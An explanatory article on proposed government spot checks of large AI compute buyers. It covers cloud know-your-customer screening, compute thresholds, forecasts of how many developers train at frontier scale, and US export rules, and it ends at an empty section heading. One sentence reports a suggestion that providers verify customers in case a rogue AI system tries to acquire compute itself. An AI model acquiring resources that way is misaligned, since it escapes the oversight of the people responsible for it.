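# Government Spot Checks and Investigations of Large AI Compute Buyers

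## Customer screening for AI compute and the proposal for government checks

Government spot checks of large AI compute buyers are a proposed form of AI oversight. Officials would directly examine the few companies that obtain very large amounts of computing power, instead of relying only on cloud companies to vet their own customers. The idea comes from a single sentence in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan, then at Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Most of the paper concerns a different measure, which would require cloud companies to find out who their customers are. Spot checks are a response to a weakness in that measure.

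### Compute and how companies rent it

Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. More compute typically gives a more capable model, so frontier developers, who build the most capable models of the day, keep using more of it. Egan and Heim wrote that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010.

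Heim and Egan (2023) estimated the chips and money needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. They assumed Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed and priced at $5 per chip-hour. To finish in 60 days, a developer would need at least 48,000 chips, which comes to about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $350 million. Fewer of the later chips are needed for the same work, but the figures give an idea of the scale.

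Most developers cannot afford to build data centres of this kind, so they rent from a compute provider, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. Unlike an ordinary cloud purchase, an order for more than 512 AI chips in 2023 usually required negotiation with the provider, according to Heim and Egan. Training also needs chips with very fast links between them, so a developer gains little from chips scattered across many sites, and providers often design a cluster around one customer's needs. They bill by the chip-hour. A provider therefore knows who has placed a very large order and can calculate the most FLOP it could yield without looking at the customer's data. It knows much less about what the customer does with the chips, and some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see what the customer is running.

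Lawyers call this arrangement remote access because the customer uses the chips over a network without possessing them. A provider can cut off a rented cluster at any time, which gives a government options that it lacks with exported chips, since it cannot recall them.

### Know-your-customer rules in banking

Customer screening, also called know-your-customer or KYC, comes from finance. US law requires banks to identify their customers, assess the risk each one poses, examine riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Banks must also identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The US definition covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, enforces these rules.

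The history of bank reporting that Egan and Heim describe is not entirely encouraging. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasive behaviour from customers. FinCEN has since had trouble with shell companies, which do little business of their own and can hide their beneficial owners. A bank may follow every step correctly and still not identify the person behind such a company.

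Cloud companies had no comparable duty when Egan and Heim wrote their proposal in 2023. A US provider could sell access to advanced AI chips without actively verifying who the customer was. US rules have changed since then, most recently in November 2026.

### What Egan and Heim proposed

The scheme depends on a threshold amount of compute above which the duties apply. Egan and Heim wanted to measure it in total FLOP, since providers can convert their billing records into that unit, and suggested starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while better defences against misuse might justify raising it. In their December comment, Heim and Egan supported a higher starting point, the 10^26 FLOP in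 President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. No existing model had reached that level, so the threshold would apply only to the next generation of models.

Providers would screen each above-threshold customer by identifying it and its beneficial owners, verifying the details against public registries, asking in general terms what the compute was for, and keeping records. For customers whose needs grow, Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without being screened, the provider would end its access.

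Some customers would also trigger a report to the government. Officials would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report anyone who matched one. The suggested factors include:

- a place on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions
- strong links to a country of concern, through owners, directors or data traffic
- funding from an unclear source
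- a request for significantly more compute than developers typically use for the leading models.

The last of these has nothing to do with nationality. An American start-up with American money could match it.

To run this system, Egan and Heim propose a new unit in the Commerce Department, responsible for AI regulatory policy, that would draw on BIS, FinCEN and outside researchers. The government could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer found in violation, and could fine providers that deliberately ignored their duties. They also suggest financial rewards for whistleblowers. They give no staffing figure for the unit, but for comparison they cite FinCEN's 2024 federal budget allocation of $229 million, which included funding for 350 staff, though FinCEN oversees a financial system with far more customers.

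### The sentence on spot checks

Egan and Heim raise the idea of spot checks when discussing the use of shell companies for evasion. Their main remedy for this is a disclosure rule, due to start in January 2024, that would require companies registered in the US to report the people who control them. They think the rule could reduce the risk, but expect malicious actors to keep hiding their identities because advanced AI is so valuable. They add that relatively few entities will seek large amounts of advanced compute "in the near term", and that a government enforcement team "could consider undertaking their own investigations and spot checks on companies".

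The paper's proposal for spot checks is brief and tentative. It uses "could consider" for the checks but "should" for the screening scheme and the Commerce unit. It does not specify how officials would choose companies, what legal power they would use, or what would happen to a company that failed. "Companies" most naturally means buyers, because the surrounding text is about shell companies and entities seeking compute, but it could also cover providers. The paper's recommendations do not mention spot checks. When Heim and Egan returned to the subject of shell companies in December, they recommended that providers collect ownership details and did not mention government checks.

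The argument for checking only very large customers is that officials cannot visit every cloud customer but might manage to check a few. This works only while few customers are that large, and Egan and Heim expected their number to grow. They predicted that the compute needed for training would keep doubling every six to 12 months, and that more developers would cross the threshold as it did. A government that adopted the idea would have to raise the threshold from time to time or check more companies.

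In the part of the paper on enforcement, Egan and Heim separately suggest that, depending on how the threat develops, it may be worth dedicating government resources to "actively seek out and investigate potential violations". A footnote gives the examples of searching the dark web for undisclosed resale of large amounts of AI compute and gathering intelligence. Unlike a spot check, which needs a list of known large buyers, a search for hidden resale is useful for finding compute users who are not on any list.

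### Checking the buyer and checking the provider

A government team could examine either the buyer renting the compute or the provider. For a buyer, the team would check whether the company is what it claims to be and uses the compute as it said it would. That might mean tracing the owners, visiting the offices, or asking for evidence about a training run. For a provider, the team would check whether it screens its customers properly, and most of the evidence is in the provider's own files.

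Inspecting a provider and investigating a buyer can give opposite results on the same transaction. Suppose a shell company submits genuine incorporation papers and names a plausible director who is fronting for someone else. If the provider verifies everything and keeps good records, an inspector who reviews the provider will find nothing wrong, and only an inquiry into the buyer has much chance of identifying the real owner. Conversely, a provider that asks its customers no questions may, by luck, serve only honest ones. Checks on buyers therefore cannot replace checks on providers, which cover the many customers whom officials will never visit.

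Egan and Heim also worried about how a regulator with little technical experience would notice that a cloud company was failing to carry out the scheme. Private firms may do part of this work. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, chip exporters must obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its own customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

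Some companies train models in data centres that they own, so there is no outside seller to screen them. Egan and Heim allowed for their scheme to cover this in-house compute, with the company monitoring its own use and keeping its own records. The company would then be screening itself, which makes it an obvious candidate for a government check.

Inquiries also differ in what triggers them. A spot check needs no prior suspicion. For example, officials might randomly pick one customer that crossed the threshold in the past six months and ask the company to show who owns it and what it trained.

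A targeted investigation begins with a lead, as in the recent case of Megaspeed, which The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) describes as a Singapore-based cloud-computing company. According to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for diverted chips detected suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers interviewed the chief executive and made an end-use check, a visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer declared and are used for the declared purpose. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe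 into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes. This case concerned where chips had gone, whereas Egan and Heim had in mind the customers of cloud companies, who may never handle a chip.

A routine audit happens on a schedule or as an ordinary condition of doing business, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. In January 2024, BIS proposed something close to routine audits of cloud providers. According to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024), the draft would have required US providers to write a customer identification programme and certify it every year, and would have let the government inspect the programme and require the provider to correct any shortcomings.

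### Export control and AI safety

Egan and Heim presented their scheme as serving two purposes. The first was to close a gap in export controls. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still legally rent the same chips through the cloud. The second was broader safety. Very capable models might help someone build a biological weapon or run automated cyberattacks, or might behave in harmful ways that nobody intended, and a government that can see who is using the most compute knows which developers to talk to. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that providers should make sure a customer is a legitimate legal entity, in case a rogue AI system tries to acquire compute of its own.

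Export control and safety both call for knowing the customer, but they direct scrutiny at different customers. Export control screening is mainly concerned with who the buyer is and where its parent company is based, and a fairly modest amount of compute can be enough to warrant scrutiny. Screening for safety depends mainly on the amount of compute and the resulting model, whatever the buyer's nationality.

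The two groups can differ widely because their thresholds are far apart. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, covers data centres that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a set of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. That is the capacity of about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). TPP measures how fast chips can work, whereas a training threshold counts the operations they have performed, so the two do not convert directly.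 But on Heim and Egan's assumptions, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 48,000 H100s 60 days, and would take 750 of them more than ten years.

An export-control officer would therefore care a great deal about a Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and very little about an American developer renting 100,000, while someone watching for the next frontier model would have the opposite priorities. Both would want to check a company from an embargoed country that rents enough compute to train at the frontier, whether openly or through a shell company. For other buyers, a team has to decide which purpose it serves before it can list whom to check. On a visit, an export-control team would look for a concealed parent company, while a team monitoring frontier development would look for an undeclared or carelessly run training project.

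## How many buyers reach frontier scale

The case for spot checks depends on large buyers being few. In 2023, Egan and Heim expected their proposed threshold to capture only "a handful of models". Nobody publishes a register of large compute buyers, so testing the claim three years later requires using counts of models, developers, customers and data centres instead.

These counts can differ widely for the same company. OpenAI is one developer, but by mid-2025 it had trained about eight models above 10^25 FLOP. It now rents from at least five cloud companies, each of which counts it as a customer, and its chips are in many buildings. An enforcement team would want to count OpenAI as one buyer.

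### Models and developers

Epoch AI, a research institute, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Twelve developers made them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19, and the rest come from Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu and Saudi Aramco. Only two models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 is at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is at about 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate that Epoch AI marks as speculative.

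The list dates from mid-2025, so the number above 10^26 is almost certainly higher now. The number is also inexact because many developers do not disclose enough to calculate their training compute, and Epoch AI then infers it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also names 22 models that are probably below 10^25 FLOP but that it cannot confidently rule out.

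For later years there are only forecasts. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected that the total compute used for AI worldwide would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that amount among larger and smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for the number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

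| Training compute above | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and arrives at similar numbers, forecasting around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 are about 10 and 80 models. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, which covers only publicly known notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

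Neither forecast gives a number of developers, but the number of models allows a rough estimate. In mid-2025 there were 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from 12 developers, or nearly three models each. At the same ratio, the 24 models that Kumar and Manning forecast above 10^26 FLOP for the end of 2026 would come from about nine developers, and the 81 for the end of 2028 from about 30. The ratio is unlikely to stay the same, because it starts near one when a threshold is new and rises as the same companies release more models. The true figure for 2026 may therefore be slightly above nine, while 30 for 2028 looks high. Both forecasts are also cumulative, so these estimates include any developers that stopped large training runs years earlier.

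The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology firms, might pass the thresholds in a proposed reporting rule, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, would have made US companies that passed a threshold report to BIS every quarter. The thresholds were a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or a cluster with fast internal links that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, according to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Akin. Companies would have had to report their plans for the next six months as well.

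The range of zero to 15 is relatively wide and leaves out foreign developers such as ByteDance and Huawei. Still, it suggests that BIS expected its rule for frontier developers to cover a group small enough to know individually. The entry for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised. If the rule had taken effect, its quarterly reports would have given the government much of the list that a spot-check team needs.

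### What the thresholds mean in chips

Working out who could afford to cross a FLOP threshold requires converting it into a number of chips. Nvidia rates its H100 at 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOP/s) for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. At 40% of that speed, a chip performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,500 chips for 90 days. This agrees closely with Heim and Egan's estimate for a 60-day run.

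The US rule of November 2026 sets its trigger in TPP, which is a chip's speed in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, gives the trigger as more than 12 million TPP. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, close to TechCrunch's figure.

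A buyer with 32,500 H100s has about 43 times as much compute as a buyer with 760. The smaller buyer could still train a fairly large model, since 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year. Renting them for a year at Heim and Egan's price of $5 per chip-hour would cost about $33 million, which a well-funded start-up or a large bank could afford.

World chip supply gives a sense of how quickly the list could grow as the threshold falls. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to perhaps 16 million H100s. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that five of the top developers were using about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at that time. That left roughly ten million for everyone else. The last column of the next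 table shows how many more buyers of each size those ten million could have supplied if split into equal blocks.

| Threshold | H100s needed | Most further buyers that the remaining chips could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | about 100 |
| Run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,500 | about 300 |
| Run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 3,250 | about 3,000 |
| 12 million TPP | 760 | about 13,000 |

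These are upper bounds, and the true numbers are much lower. Google and Meta, for example, use many of the remaining chips to recommend videos and choose advertisements. The first threshold also assumes that a cluster runs at its full rated speed, as the proposed BIS rule did. But the last column shows the risk of choosing a low threshold. A safety team that applied the November rule's 12 million TPP to buyers of every nationality could have hundreds or thousands of buyers to review. The November rule avoids most of this problem because it is limited by nationality, and few of the world's medium-sized buyers are likely to fall under it.

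### Customers and sites

CoreWeave is a US company that specialises in renting out AI chips. At the start of 2025, one customer accounted for 85% of its revenue backlog (the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil). By the end of the year, no customer accounted for more than 35%, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, and the backlog had grown from about $15 billion to $66.8 billion. It reached $104 billion in August 2026, according to Gerut (2026), *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*.

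The change is diversification, as CoreWeave says, but a 35% limit would still allow three customers to hold almost the whole backlog, and a single buyer to account for more than $23 billion of the $66.8 billion. The backlog also measures future revenue, which is only a rough guide to who is using the chips today. Still, the figures show that a large AI cloud company can have very few customers that matter for a frontier-scale check, even while its total number of customers grows.

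Adding up the large customers of every provider would count some developers several times. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have contracts with CoreWeave, and all three also get compute elsewhere. Epoch AI lists Microsoft and Oracle among OpenAI's main suppliers, and OpenAI has since added Google and Amazon. A team working from provider records would have to merge these accounts to count the buyers. Merging them would also show each developer's total across providers, which no single provider can see.

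Counts of data centres are a less useful guide to the number of buyers, because one large site may serve a dozen customers and a large customer may occupy a dozen sites. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, the capacity they considered sufficient for a large training run. Most of these did not contain specialised AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many did. The 10-megawatt threshold is also out of date. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would support about 9,000, but a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need around 35 megawatts.

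### Do buyers fall into two groups?

Egan and Heim expected a "bimodal distribution" of compute users, in which most customers would use far less than the threshold, a few would use far more, and hardly anyone would be close to it. They based this on the enormous differences in how much compute AI systems use, the cost of the largest runs and the small number of frontier developers. If they are right, the exact threshold hardly matters, and a provider can be fairly sure which customers to screen when they place an order.

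The largest developers have far more compute than ordinary cloud customers. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five in Epoch AI's estimates, had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, or 19 times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires. OpenAI had about 54 times the required amount, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under two days if all its chips ran at 40% of peak speed. No plausible error in the estimates would put any of these companies near the threshold.

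Below them, the evidence for a gap is poor. Of the 25 models on the mid-2025 list for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate, nine lie between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the line. Their developers include Google, Mistral, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. Another 22 models lie somewhere near or below the line. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so which of these models make the list depends partly on chance.

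The forecasts support the same conclusion. Kumar and Manning expect about seven models a year within a factor of three of the largest run to date, about 15 within a factor of ten, and 20 to 24 within a factor of 30. Each step down adds roughly the same number of models, so there is no gap in the middle. Egan and Heim's claim may have been accurate in 2023, when their proposed threshold was at the frontier and only a few models had reached it. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold falls behind the frontier and more developers end up near it.

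A customer's total compute use can exceed that of its largest training run, which complicates the comparison. Egan and Heim noted that repeated experiments could bring a developer's total to two to four times the compute of the training run. Counting that total would put frontier developers further above the threshold and bring some smaller developers up to it. For example, a company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP might use 10^26 in all.

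Inference, the work of running a finished model for its users, puts more buyers in the middle range. Egan and Heim left it outside the scope of their paper, but Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and development. Companies that have never trained a frontier model can also need a lot of compute for inference. A business that runs other developers' open-weight models (models that anyone can download) might use 30,000 H100s all year, and the bills from its compute provider would resemble a frontier developer's.

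Providers measure use in chip-hours, so a threshold based on the total would include large inference businesses, which may be of little interest to a team looking for undeclared training. A threshold based on training alone would exclude them, but providers would then have to know what their customers were using the chips for. Egan and Heim hoped that network traffic patterns might eventually distinguish training from inference without exposing customers' data.

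Reinforcement learning makes that distinction harder to draw. A developer has a model attempt many problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to favour the successful ones. Producing the attempts is essentially inference, and it can take much of the compute. A developer can also start with an open-weight model and spend its money on this later stage, without paying for the huge initial run that Egan and Heim had in mind. Epoch AI's forecast does not count such later training separately. It treats DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. A company that did extensive reinforcement learning on another developer's model might therefore buy a lot of compute and add nothing to the forecast.

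It is sometimes unclear which company's total should include the compute used for inference. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the chips. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total and estimates that including it might add around 25%. OpenAI is large enough to belong on a list of large compute buyers either way, but the choice could determine whether a smaller developer with a popular model belongs on it.

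The evidence supports half of the two-group claim. A small group of very large users exists, and officials can identify its members without much trouble. But many other organisations use amounts in between, and whether they face a check depends on where the threshold is set and what is counted.

### Developers that own their chips

Some of the largest users of compute do not rent it from another company. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google has about a quarter. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory mostly use their parent companies' chips. xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, was the only large independent developer to own most of the compute it used. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute.

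Epoch AI attributes 6.1 million H100-equivalents to the five developers at the end of 2025. Roughly half of that, about 3.2 million, belonged to Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI, which relied mainly on their own group's chips. The exact share is uncertain because Google and Meta do not publish how much of their compute goes to frontier AI. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind alone is one million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

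A list compiled only from cloud companies' customer records would therefore include OpenAI and Anthropic but could omit Google DeepMind, which may have had as much compute as OpenAI. Such omissions are easy to correct because the companies are well known. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have avoided them by requiring whoever trained the model or acquired the cluster to report, whether or not a cloud company was involved.

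Companies also change roles. Meta began signing large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025, so it now rents data centre capacity as well as owning it. SpaceX now rents out some of its data centres. Anthropic has agreed to take all of Colossus 1, a site in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of its larger neighbouring site, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Google, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, also rents from SpaceX. A list organised by who uses the compute would stay accurate longer than one that sorts companies into buyers and providers.

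### How long the number will stay small

With the threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP, the list of buyers is probably manageable now, but it will grow. The rough conversion above gives around ten developers at the end of 2026 and perhaps 20 to 30 two years later, not counting companies that use as much compute for inference. A specialised team could still get to know 30 companies. If Epoch AI's median forecast of more than 200 models by 2030 is right, a model of that size will be fairly ordinary by then.

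The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the compute outside the five top developers grew at that rate, the maximum number of further buyers able to train at 10^26 FLOP would rise from about 300 to more than 1,800 in two years.

The leading companies may take much of the new compute supply. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that compute use will become concentrated in the leading AI companies by the end of 2027. In an illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. This would keep the number of very large buyers small, but it would not necessarily reduce the number above a fixed threshold, because a smaller share of a much larger supply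 can still be more chips than before.

A threshold that moves with the frontier gives a steadier count. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of six to 35. The number of developers would be lower, since some release more than one such model in a year. The forecast's stability depends partly on the assumption that the largest run uses between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, which leaves room for two to 20 runs of that size.

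Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 depends heavily on how many companies keep investing in large models. Its median forecast is that 11 models will have been trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run. The number is three in its low scenario, where only one or two developers keep investing heavily, and 56 in its high scenario, where investment is plentiful and spread among many companies.

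A moving threshold suits a team with a fixed number of inspectors because the work stays roughly constant through 2028. But it drops models once much larger ones exist, whether or not the older models have become safer. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, three models exceed 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have risen to at least 10^27 FLOP. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack in 2026, a newcomer that trains a similar model in 2028 would pose much the same danger but fall below the threshold.

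## What customer screening catches and what it misses

Government checks on a few dozen large buyers are worthwhile only if they find things that a compute provider's own screening misses. Under the screening that Egan and Heim propose, a provider collects identity documents, verifies them, identifies the beneficial owners, compares the names with restricted lists, meters the customer's use and reports high-risk cases to the government. Software can do most of the collecting, comparing and metering. It is much worse at judging whether a customer is telling the truth, and this is the point at which a buyer with something to hide is most likely to avoid detection.

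### Identity documents and registries

Egan and Heim propose that providers ask each company for proof of incorporation, its registered address, its tax number, its articles of association and the names of its directors, board members and senior managers. Key staff and beneficial owners would give their date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. Most companies already keep this information for their banks, so an online form could collect it and reject incomplete applications.

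The most common error in customer screening is accepting a false document. Cloud companies that opposed a government plan for identity checks argued that sophisticated actors could easily fool them with fake IDs, according to The Record. Screening can also turn away an honest customer, for example because two documents spell a foreign name differently.

Next, the provider compares the documents with government registries. Software can do this wherever a registry is online, and the check will catch companies that do not exist or have dissolved. But a registry entry shows only that someone registered the company, so the check will not expose a director who is fronting for somebody else.

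### Owners and restricted lists

A provider depends largely on what the customer declares to identify its beneficial owners. The usual 25% ownership test can also be evaded. If five investors each hold 20% of a company, none of them counts as a beneficial owner by shareholding. One of them might still have substantial control, but a provider would have to read contracts and ask questions to find out.

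Egan and Heim hoped the January 2024 US rule requiring companies to report their owners would help with shell companies. In March 2025, however, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted companies formed in the United States, so the rule no longer covers American shell companies.

Matching names against restricted lists is the easiest step to automate. Software can compare every customer, director and owner with the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list in seconds, and repeat the comparison whenever a list changes. Name matching produces false alarms when someone shares a name with a listed person, and it misses any company that is not on a list, including new subsidiaries of listed companies. BIS tried to address this by extending its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed entities, but in November 2025 it suspended that rule until 9 November 2026, unless it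 extended the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### Metering and the 50% and 80% warnings

Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so metering needs little extra work. A customer renting 32,500 H100s, enough to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, would trigger the 50% warning on day 45 and the 80% warning on day 72. The provider would then have 18 days to finish screening before the customer reached the threshold. A customer with 54 times as many chips, roughly OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, would go from 80% to 100% in about eight hours, so the provider has to screen a customer that large before signing the contract.

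The meter gives only an estimate, because the provider counts hours and has to assume how many operations the chips perform in each hour. If it cautiously assumes that chips always run at full speed, the meter will reach the 10^26 threshold when a customer running them at 40% has performed only 4 × 10^25 operations. The meter can also undercount. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer training in 8-bit could complete 10^26 operations when a meter set for 16-bit shows only half that.

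A buyer can also split its orders. If it buys 40% of the threshold from each of three providers, none of them will issue even the first warning, although the buyer has 120% in total. A single training run is hard to split this way because its chips need fast links to each other, but a developer could run its experiments with one provider and its main training run with another. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch such buyers, though providers would need to be careful not to violate antitrust law.

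### The stated purpose and high-risk reports

A provider would also ask what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet it. Egan and Heim concede that the answer "can be difficult to verify in practice", because cloud companies promise their customers privacy. They suggest comparing it with what the provider already knows, such as the type of cluster, how the customer wants the chips networked and how many chip-hours it uses. If a customer said it would serve a finished model but ordered the kind of network used for training, the provider would have a reason to ask more, although a start-up that had changed its plans would show the same mismatch.

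The last step is for the provider to report high-risk signs to the government. Software can flag some of these automatically, such as a login from an internet address in a country of concern, though the customer can avoid this by routing its traffic through another country. Other signs need judgement. A director's current affiliation with a research institution from a country of concern, for example, would apply to many harmless academics as well as to a few people of real interest. Providers are also likely to report too much if they risk a fine for a missed report but not for a needless one.

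### The *Global Shell Games* experiment

All these steps assume that the firms responsible for identity checks actually make them. The best-known test of that assumption is *Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. It measured how many firms that set up companies for clients identify the real owner, as international standards require.

The three researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. They varied the emails at random to compare the replies. In some, the supposed client came from a low-risk country, while others contained strong hints of corruption or terrorist financing. In some, the researchers mentioned the international rules on identification, and in some they offered to pay extra to avoid them.

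Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Many firms seemed not to react to obvious signs of crime. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties, but offering them extra money made them noticeably less likely to ask for certified documents.

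These percentages probably do not apply to large compute orders. The researchers only emailed firms and recorded what they asked for; they did not go on to buy a company. Many firms never replied, and some of those may have been refusing quietly, so the share of all approaches that would have led to an anonymous company is lower than 48%. A provider negotiating a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars will at least want to know that the customer can pay, so it is very unlikely that 22% of providers would ask such a customer for nothing.

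The experiment matters more for what happens before the buyer contacts a provider, because a buyer that can easily obtain an anonymous company already has the genuine papers it needs to pass the provider's checks. The effect of money is also worrying, since a provider's sales staff have a much bigger incentive to overlook a doubtful answer than a firm that earns a small fee for each company it sets up. Officials could use fictitious customers to run a similar test on compute providers. This would measure how well providers screen but would not find real violators.

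### The 2024 proposal for US cloud providers

As of December 2026, US law requires only parts of this screening. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), issued that January, was the most direct attempt at a general duty. It would have made US cloud providers identify their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Before opening an account, a provider would have had to obtain the customer's name, address, beneficial owners, means of payment, contact details and the places from which the customer would use the service. The provider could have verified these with documents or by other means, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would also have had to explain in a written programme when it would refuse, restrict or close an account that it could not verify.

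A separate AI rule would have required providers to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, if they had "knowledge" of the transaction. According to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), knowledge included awareness of a high probability, and the government could infer that awareness from wilful blindness.

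The proposal did not cover accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all US persons. Providers would have had to use reasonable diligence to check a claim to be American, but a foreign buyer with a convincing American front would have escaped both the identity check and the rest of the rule. The proposal also would not have covered an American developer secretly training a dangerous model.

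The proposal has not become law. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) records no step after public comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the AGORA database still lists the rule as proposed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the AI-training reports. Sanctions law still bars providers from dealing with certain people and companies, but providers have no general duty to find out who is renting AI chips in data centres inside the United States.

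### The November 2026 rule on remote access

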